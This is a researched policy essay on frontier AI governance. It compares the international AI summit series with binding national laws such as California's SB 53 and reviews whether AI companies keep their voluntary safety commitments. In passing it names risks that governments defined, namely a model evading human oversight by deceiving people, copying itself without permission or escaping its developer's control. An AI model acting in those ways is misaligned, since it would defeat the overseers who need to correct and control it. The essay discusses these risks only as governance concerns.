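# Frontier AI governance: a single summit series or binding national regulation?

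## What are summits, national laws and treaties each supposed to do?

Frontier AI governance is the attempt by governments to manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. For example, a model could help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or humans could lose control of it. Since 2023, governments have mainly used international summits and laws. At the summits, states issue declarations and companies make promises. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England, followed by Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the next will be in Geneva in June 2027. Individual jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have passed the laws. Some people also want a treaty, which would create legal duties between states.

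The choice matters because very few companies build these models, while people almost anywhere could suffer the harm. The European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), counted only "a handful" of developers in the highest-risk class of models under the EU's main AI law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the number at five to ten. It finds even fewer companies in the supply chain behind them, with only one to three at many steps, whereas every type of nuclear equipment under international export control has at least six makers. A government with one of these developers in its country can regulate it through ordinary law. Most governments have none and need some other means of influence, such as control over access to their market or a seat at an international meeting.

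### The basic terms

"Frontier AI" is a relative term. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed a set of promises in Seoul. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI when more advanced models appear, even if it hasn't changed.

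Unlike a promise, a law needs a test that developers can check in advance. Legislators have mostly settled on a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model attracts extra duties. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. California set its threshold at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would meet the European presumption but fall outside the Californian law. Belfield explains that legislators would rather go by what a model can do, but often nobody knows that until training is over, and by then someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Compute is a good proxy only if it tracks capability closely, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms could weaken that link. To get around this problem, the Commission can also use other criteria to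 decide that a model should face the extra duties.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The Seoul promises are the standard example. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

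Binding regulation is law whose breach can bring a legal order or a penalty. One example is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

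A treaty-style agreement creates legal duties between states. The closest example for AI is the Framework Convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It covers frontier models only insofar as they affect human rights and democratic government. Signatures alone do not bring it into force. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, one ratification (the EU's) and no date of entry into force.

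### How binding is binding?

Under both the Seoul companies' commitments and California's legislation, a developer publishes nearly the same document, setting out its own tests, thresholds and precautions. The documents differ in legal standing, and political scientists have fairly exact terms for that difference.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legalization into three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule creates a legal duty, so that others can judge conduct under it by legal procedures and arguments. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently.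 The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was binding and precise but delegated little. America's Sherman Antitrust Act is vague, and works because courts have spent a long time deciding what it means.

The table applies their scale to four instruments. The placements are interpretations of the texts, and another reader could reasonably move one or two of them by one step.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
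|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration (Bletchley, 2023) | Very low: states "resolve" and "affirm" | Low: broad aims, no deadlines except a further meeting | Very low: a forum for more talks |
| Company pledge (Seoul, 2024) | None in law: the signatories call it voluntary | Moderate: a named document and a due date, but each company picks its own thresholds | Very low: outside evaluators have a role only if the company gives them one |
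| Statute (California's SB 53, 2025) | High | High on reports and deadlines, lower on what a framework must contain | High: a state office receives reports, the Attorney General sues, courts decide |
| Inspected treaty (Chemical Weapons Convention) | High | High | High: an international inspectorate visits sites |

No AI treaty has inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an idea of what one with inspectors would look like. Its inspectorate makes routine visits to weapons-related sites and to parts of the chemical industry. According to the American Chemical Society, a member state can also trigger a short-notice "challenge" inspection at any location in another member state that it suspects of cheating. The United Nations counted 3,259 chemical weapons inspections up to September 2019. Yet by 2021 no state had asked for a challenge inspection, and it is hard to know whether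 the option alone deters cheating.

The table shows how legalised each instrument is, not how good it is. Abbott and colleagues warn against treating legalisation as a ranking from worst to best, and they distinguish it from strictness and effect, which people often confuse with it. A non-binding declaration and a statute can have identical content, and states and companies sometimes ignore hard rules and follow soft ones. SB 53 is an example of hard law with fairly light contents. It scores high on obligation and delegation, but its maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the framework duty begins, and it doesn't forbid the release of any model for being too dangerous.

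### Five jobs

The three dimensions describe an instrument's form. To judge whether an arrangement works well, we also need to know what it has to do. Governing frontier AI involves five jobs: agreeing on the risks, setting rules, obtaining information, enforcing the rules, and revising them as models change.

Agreement on the risks matters because governments will not pay to prevent a danger they do not believe in. The British government told the UK Parliament that the Bletchley summit's objectives included a shared understanding of frontier risks and a process for further collaboration. In the resulting *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control, and acknowledged a potential for "catastrophic" harm. They did not settle how much harm that is, so they could sign the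 declaration with quite different amounts in mind. Such differences emerge only when someone has to set a threshold, as California's legislators did. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. They then limited it to certain routes, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

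Setting rules means choosing which developers they cover and what those developers must do. The difficult part is who decides how much danger is tolerable. Under the Seoul promises, each company sets its own limit, with advice from its government "as appropriate". SB 53 also lets developers set the limit, but the state then holds them to it.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new cutting-edge model only when its developer announced it publicly or chose to tell them beforehand. Reporting duties give governments more information. Large developers in California, for example, must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. But the developers write these summaries themselves, whereas verification means that someone other than the party making a promise checks whether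 it has been kept. That requires access to the models or the data centres, and staff who understand what they are looking at.

Obligation and delegation matter most for enforcement. If a state breaks a binding agreement, another state that has signed it can bring legal claims and seek legal remedies. With a non-binding text, as Abbott and colleagues put it, states can still make "normative claims" and use political remedies, which in practice means complaint, embarrassment and pressure. These sometimes work, particularly on governments and firms that care about their reputation.

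Revision gets too little attention, given how fast the models change. The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure by delegated act, a secondary rule that does not require reopening the statute. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Seoul companies gave themselves the quickest method, since they may change their approach whenever the science changes, provided they explain why publicly. Because the companies can rewrite their own commitments, those commitments are easy to keep current but very hard to enforce. Treaties can change too. States agreed a vague ozone convention in 1985 and added the far more exact Montreal Protocol two years later.

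### Three disputes under one name

People who argue about "summits or statutes" are often asking different questions. Some are asking which should be the main instrument, that is, whether political attention, if it is scarce, should go into the next communiqué or the next bill. In this sense summits and statutes do compete, at least for ministers' time.

Others assume that both will exist but disagree about which should come first. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that American companies intended to keep their promises in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On that view, promises are an interim step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on advanced AI, similarly welcomed the Seoul pledges in the UK government's announcement and said that they would "obviously" need to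 be accompanied by other regulatory measures. Belfield starts instead with domestic regulation, which an international agency would later harmonise and monitor, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Promises may also take the pressure off legislators, so that binding law never follows. The subtitle of Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (2010) lists the ways binding and non-binding rules can relate as "Alternatives, Complements, and Antagonists".

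The remaining dispute is whether one forum should keep national efforts roughly aligned. Someone can want countries to rely mainly on statutes and still want a single summit series to align those statutes. Belfield seems to hold this position, having also co-written the main proposal for strengthening the summits, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), with Velasco, Martinet and colleagues. The Bletchley governments' stated agenda is also compatible with it. Half of that agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and the other half was for each country to build its own policies, which the governments expected to differ.

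### The case for each side

Supporters of the summits point first to the range of countries involved. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley text, which calls many of the risks "inherently international in nature", and no legislature can put both countries under one set of rules. Velasco and colleagues argue that no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, calls the series the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance. Regular meetings also put pressure on companies, because a company that promises something in Seoul knows that ministers will ask about it in Paris. Velasco and colleagues credit the meetings with strengthening safety teams inside companies and with commitments on which the EU's later Code of Practice for general-purpose models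 could build. (They wrote before the Paris summit, with help from people who had organised the earlier ones, so this is partly an insiders' account.) Governments that do not yet know which rules will work, or that guard their sovereignty, may also accept a non-binding text now where they would refuse a binding one, and a non-binding text is easier to correct.

One argument for binding law is that it covers developers that would rather not take part. A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that choose to make it, on terms they accept, and for as long as they choose to keep it. In findings reproduced by AGORA, California's legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but concluded that reporting was still not consistent or sufficient across developers and that the public needed mandatory, standardised reports. A statute can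 require companies to disclose information they would prefer to keep private, protect employees who disclose it, and penalise false statements. It also stays in force when a new summit host changes the agenda. Because so few companies build frontier models, a handful of jurisdictions could cover most of them without waiting for global agreement.

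## What has the AI summit series produced, and why does its agenda change?

A new host can redirect the AI summits because the series has no charter, membership rules or permanent staff. Velasco and colleagues point out that states usually set up an organisation first, and its secretariat then convenes the summits, as happens with the UN's annual climate conferences. The AI summits began without such an organisation, and nobody has created one yet.

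### How a summit comes together

The host government picks a theme and decides whom to invite. Officials led by "sherpas", the personal representatives of presidents and prime ministers, then negotiate a text. Ministers or leaders endorse the text at the summit. Companies don't sign it, but at some summits they make separate promises, which the host announces.

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, and a working group on governance met for seven months beforehand. The group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group wanted to identify which parts of AI governance already existed and which were missing.

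EU governments approved the summit text by written vote on 6 February, four days before the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels it a non-binding instrument. Italy voted in favour but reserved its position on the text's proposed platform for public interest AI, because it had too few details about the project. A draft from the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still gives the number of participants as "XX countries". In that draft, the participants report that they have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". That reference was removed after the EU vote, and in the published version the participants only take note of discussions in other forums. The working group's co-chairs issued their own statement.

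### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government invited 28 participants to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and all of them signed the declaration. New Zealand joined a year later, according to the UK government. The declaration mentions privacy, bias and the digital divide, but the agenda at its end deals only with frontier risk.

Bletchley also included a smaller meeting on its last day, where ten countries and the EU discussed testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, was not in this group. The meeting produced a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection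 from the think tank Carnegie India, describe this as an agreement to state-led testing before deployment. That reading is generous, because the governments said they would plan to invest in testing and to share results where they safely could, and no company committed to holding back a model until a government had tested it.

South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. "Safety" was dropped from the title and became one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Even so, the summit produced the series' most specific text on frontier risk. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example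 by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the level at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. If they had succeeded, governments would have had a common standard for judging the thresholds that companies set for themselves. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no mention of this plan.

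China, Brazil and Ireland all signed at Bletchley but are missing from the ministers' list. Velasco and colleagues report that the Bletchley participants also came to Seoul, so China may well have attended and declined to sign. Only the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris drew participants from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight of those countries, including China and India, signed its statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Their six priorities included wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and sustainability, and they welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use. The word "frontier" does not appear in the statement. In its only paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and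 promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement (Business Standard, 2025), apparently for different reasons. Singh and colleagues quote the British complaint that it lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. They infer the American position from the vice president's speech in Paris, in which he urged more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. More on security might have won over the British, but it's hard to see what France could have added on governance to satisfy both.

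The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was far larger than the earlier summits. Singh and colleagues report that about 600,000 people attended in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government and over 300 exhibitors. India's public broadcaster reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration when the summit closed (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed it.

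They gave up little by doing so. The revised draft that went to EU governments a week before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about three pages. Signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a platform for sharing successful uses, and a playbook on training workers. The draft never uses the word "risk". Its closest reference is a remark that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects", which Singh and colleagues' account shows survived in the final declaration. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," TIME reported. The American government evidently saw no conflict between that position and its endorsement of the declaration.

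The companies' promises changed too. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Both measures are useful, but they don't have much to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments on AI risk.

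| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Mentions of safety | What governments undertook on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Build shared evidence; develop national policies based on risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 14 | Seek thresholds for severe risk before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | 6 | Nothing specific |
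| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia | 0 | Nothing specific; "security aspects" need more study |

Singh and colleagues counted the mentions of safety, and seem to have included the word "safe". The counts are a crude measure, since a text can mention safety often and contain no commitments. The Paris count of six overstates the statement's attention to safety, because two of the six mentions are in the sentence thanking the earlier summits.

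### What has lasted

The summits' declarations become outdated quickly. The more durable products of the series are a scientific report, a set of government institutes and the promises companies made in Seoul, all of which came out of the first two summits.

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" paper led by Yoshua Bengio. The British government told the UK Parliament that the paper would gather the latest research and build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit and a full one before Paris. Thirty countries, the UN and the EU backed the first edition, and 75 experts oversaw it. A second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, but the United States withheld its support.

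The report does the most basic job in governing frontier AI, agreeing on the risks, better than a declaration can. Scientists writing a review have to state the evidence and where they disagree about it, whereas diplomats can settle such a disagreement by choosing a vaguer word. However, summit hosts have felt free to ignore the report, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi draft mentions it. The report has continued because it has its own chair and contributors.

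Britain launched the first AI safety institute at Bletchley, to test advanced models and study their risks. The United States, Singapore and others followed, which Singh and colleagues call the "Bletchley effect". At Seoul the smaller group of leaders agreed to link these institutes. Their declaration, which the UK government published, supports "nurturing networks" among them. An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), promises cooperation based on openness and reciprocity. By early 2025 the network had members from nine countries, including Kenya, plus the EU's AI Office. The ministers in Seoul had hoped that institutes would share evaluation datasets and agree on guidelines for testing. Common guidelines matter to developers too, because companies that sell worldwide want to avoid incompatible tests in different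 countries.

The institutes answer to national governments, though, and have changed with them. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a more openly pro-industry brief and national security as its priority. Both still test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, so this part of their work has changed less than the new names imply. A more serious limitation of the network is that China doesn't belong to it. Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit series that relied heavily on the network could discourage China from taking part.

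The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing the series has to a rulebook. The text in AGORA contains eight numbered undertakings on managing risk, internal accountability and openness. Some are fairly exact: a company has to explain how it chose its risk thresholds, give examples of situations it would consider intolerable and monitor how close its models are to those thresholds. The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out purely rhetorical limits. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and the UK government had added more organisations by February 2025.

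Other parts are looser. A company may withhold information if it judges that publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check its work. There are no deadlines after the one for the first safety framework, and no organisation is responsible for collecting and comparing the frameworks. Researchers have had to do this on their own initiative, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the wording of twelve frameworks so vague that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept their promises.

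### Why the agenda moved

The host's control of the agenda is the obvious explanation for the move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". Velasco and colleagues observed before Paris that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. France added work, innovation and culture. India organised its summit around "people, planet and progress" and wanted to discuss using AI in farming, health care and schools. A host that puts money and prestige into a summit will naturally want it to address what its own voters and companies care about. Unfinished work can drop off the agenda as a result. For example, governments started the work on thresholds under one pair of hosts, and the next pair had no obligation to resume it.

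Summits with an organiser in common have had similar agendas. Britain hosted Bletchley and helped run Seoul, where the agenda stayed close to Bletchley's. India co-chaired Paris, and its own summit a year later took up many of the same themes, such as access and energy. Four summits are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is consistent with the agenda depending on who is organising.

Host control only partly explains the changing agenda, because governments were changing their minds at the same time. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes for reasons unrelated to France or India. By 2025 the American administration was hostile to international rules for AI, and it would presumably have resisted a strong text on frontier risk from any host. Most of the 100 or so countries in Paris and New Delhi also have no frontier developer, and many of them worry more about getting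 affordable access to the technology. The hosts set the agenda, but frontier risk dropped off it so easily because few of the governments with influence over frontier developers insisted on keeping it.

### Showcase or wider table?

Critics think the later summits became trade fairs. TIME described the New Delhi summit as partly an advertisement for India's AI prowess. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Singh and colleagues put the investment announced at over $200 billion, and India's IT minister, quoted in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone. A government that is courting AI companies for data centres has a conflict of interest when it also has to ask them for safety commitments.

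Singh and colleagues defend the wider agenda, arguing that if only the countries and companies at the frontier decide what AI governance covers, the rules may entrench their lead. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, and it drew the most endorsements. They believe it showed that a developing country can set the terms of a major discussion about technology, and that later hosts will find this hard to reverse. The governments at Bletchley had already promised to include more countries and to help developing ones build AI capacity, so the subject was part of the series before India hosted it.

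This argument has considerable merit, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for it. Bletchley had 28 countries because Britain kept the guest list short, and every guest signed. Nobody knows how many of the 90 would have signed a text about catastrophic risk. The countries that gained a voice in Paris and New Delhi also did not get to use it on frontier risk, though an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would affect them too. The Seoul summit had covered innovation and inclusivity alongside safety and still produced a detailed passage on weapons and loss of control. The agenda can therefore widen without dropping its original subject, and the critics' stronger complaint is that the subject was dropped.

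### A proposal to fix the series

Velasco and colleagues tried to design a solution to this problem. Their paper came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, so they based it on the two earlier summits, which they considered successes. For each part of the design, they compared several options and recommended one or a mixture.

| Question | Options | Recommendation | Main drawbacks |
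|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation; competitive bids; rotation among regions; joint hosts | Bids within a rotation of regions, decided two years ahead | Bidding favours rich countries and can cause political quarrels |
| Who does the staff work? | The host; a small lasting team plus the host's staff; an independent secretariat | The small lasting team | Someone has to keep paying for it |
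| Who takes part? | Whoever the host invites; a fixed membership; a core group plus guests; every country | Two tracks with different members | Guests may resent the core group |
| Who sets the agenda? | The host; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts together, with a steering committee | Hosts lose some freedom, and large countries may dominate |

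They also wanted one summit a year, with a technical meeting in between to check progress on earlier promises. An independent secretariat would give the most continuity, but it would need a host organization. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that already supports similar work, is an obvious candidate, but China is not a member.

The proposal centres on two tracks. Track 1 would cover only the most advanced AI. Membership would depend on criteria such as having frontier developers, expert talent or relevant laws, and leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest, with a much wider set of countries and an agenda chosen by the host. Any political declaration should concentrate on Track 1. With both tracks, India, for example, could hold a summit on farming and health care while keeping frontier risk on the agenda. The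 paper acknowledges that the split might create artificial divisions within AI governance, but argues that frontier systems are distinctive enough to justify it.

Legitimacy is the largest cost. The paper suggests 16 members for Track 1, among them the United States, China, the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley. Only Track 1 members could bid to host. Companies would meanwhile have a place in a room that most governments could not enter. (One of the main co-authors works on policy at Google DeepMind, though the paper warns that not every author agrees with every recommendation.)

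Hosts would also lose some freedom to shape their summits. Velasco and colleagues think this freedom helps persuade presidents and prime ministers to invest in a summit, and that the leaders' presence helps negotiators extract promises. If a committee controls the more interesting half of the agenda, the head of government may lose interest. Perhaps for this reason, the researchers' plan leaves hosts with final authority over what their summit delivers. This is a sizeable weakness, because a host could accept a Track 1 agenda and still decline to produce anything from it.

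The paper itself ranks political will above any question of design. A permanent team would have kept track of the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, and a Track 1 committee could have put them on the Paris agenda. These changes would have been useful, but they could not have made the American government agree to the thresholds in February 2025.

### Geneva and the United Arab Emirates

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president announced it in New Delhi and named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The plans the Swiss government had published by August 2026 are modest next to India's. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives a running cost of about 6 million Swiss francs and the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust".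 Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of carrying out the government's aims. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out letting them exert undue influence.

NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the Geneva summit's two priorities as AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned to the agenda, but it refers to the use of AI, whereas many of the worries at Bletchley were about how companies develop it. Swiss minister Albert Rösti also wants to stress developing countries' participation and closer links between rule-making, science and practical applications, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

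A few of these arrangements resemble what Velasco and colleagues asked for. Governments now know the next two hosts well in advance, and the Swiss president said Switzerland would work with the Emirates. The Geneva summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency, which fits the paper's advice to coordinate with the UN. But Velasco and colleagues wanted hosts for three summits within six months and a formal membership within a year, and by August 2026 Switzerland had announced no lasting secretariat, membership criteria or separate track for frontier AI. Switzerland is not on the paper's list for Track 1, so it could not have bid under the proposed rules. The Emirates are on the list, and two of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based there.

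Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reported that Swiss officials have made "stable and effective processes" for global discussion of AI governance a key priority. This comes closest to addressing the problem that Velasco and colleagues described, of everything announced for Geneva. The officials have not said what the processes would be, or whether the Emirates would have to follow them a year later.

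## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety promises?

Outside researchers have checked whether companies kept the Seoul commitments and similar promises made elsewhere, and found that most companies publish the documents they promise. Companies are less likely to keep promises that could delay a product or open their security to scrutiny.

### The promises to the White House

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept an older set of promises. Seven of the companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

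The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split the commitment on protecting model weights into three. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) A company earned one point each for describing its cybersecurity practices for weights, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it.

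Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company got zero on any indicator for which they found no adequate public evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four.

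| Date of signing | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The July 2023 group had only two more months than the September group, so extra time can't explain much of the gap between them. High and low scorers divide more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. Inflection, the only company in the July 2023 group that is not a member, scored 36.7%.

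Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%. The next weakest area, at 34.4%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

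The highest score, 92.2% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, overstates the industry's performance because companies that make no image or audio models passed automatically. The eight companies that make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

These scores reflect only what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so security could be much better than the 17% score indicates. It could also be worse, because staff may not follow a published policy. Some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly suited them.

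The researchers also scored generously in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. Still, the study found that well over a year after most of these companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

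### Who published a framework

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, is easier to check. Twenty companies had made this promise by the time of the summit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that eight did not keep it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM and Samsung. Some of these companies are arguably not at the frontier, though all eight signed the commitment.

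The number of companies with safety frameworks has not grown. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the scientific report that began at Bletchley, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and in September 2026 still found only 12 developers with one. Zhu's collection shows that all 12 had published at least a draft by 17 February 2025, so no company had joined them in about a year and a half.

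All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, but Chinese companies have also made promises at home. According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 and pledged to assess models before making them public. The results are hard to see from outside. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

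### Whether the frameworks are usable

A threshold is useful to outsiders if two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Few of the published frameworks come close to meeting that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

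Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's. But the researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found 306 that had changed in substance. In 75% of these cases, the developer had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

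| Developer and date of revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the developer disclose the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test new models | A clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold: AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Threshold: progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Partly: it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
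| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partly: it mentioned "adjusting" the timing |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training of a sufficiently capable model until adequate security is in place | Delay as needed if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Yes |
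| xAI, June 2026 | Keep the dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | Apply unspecified criteria with a margin of security | No account published |

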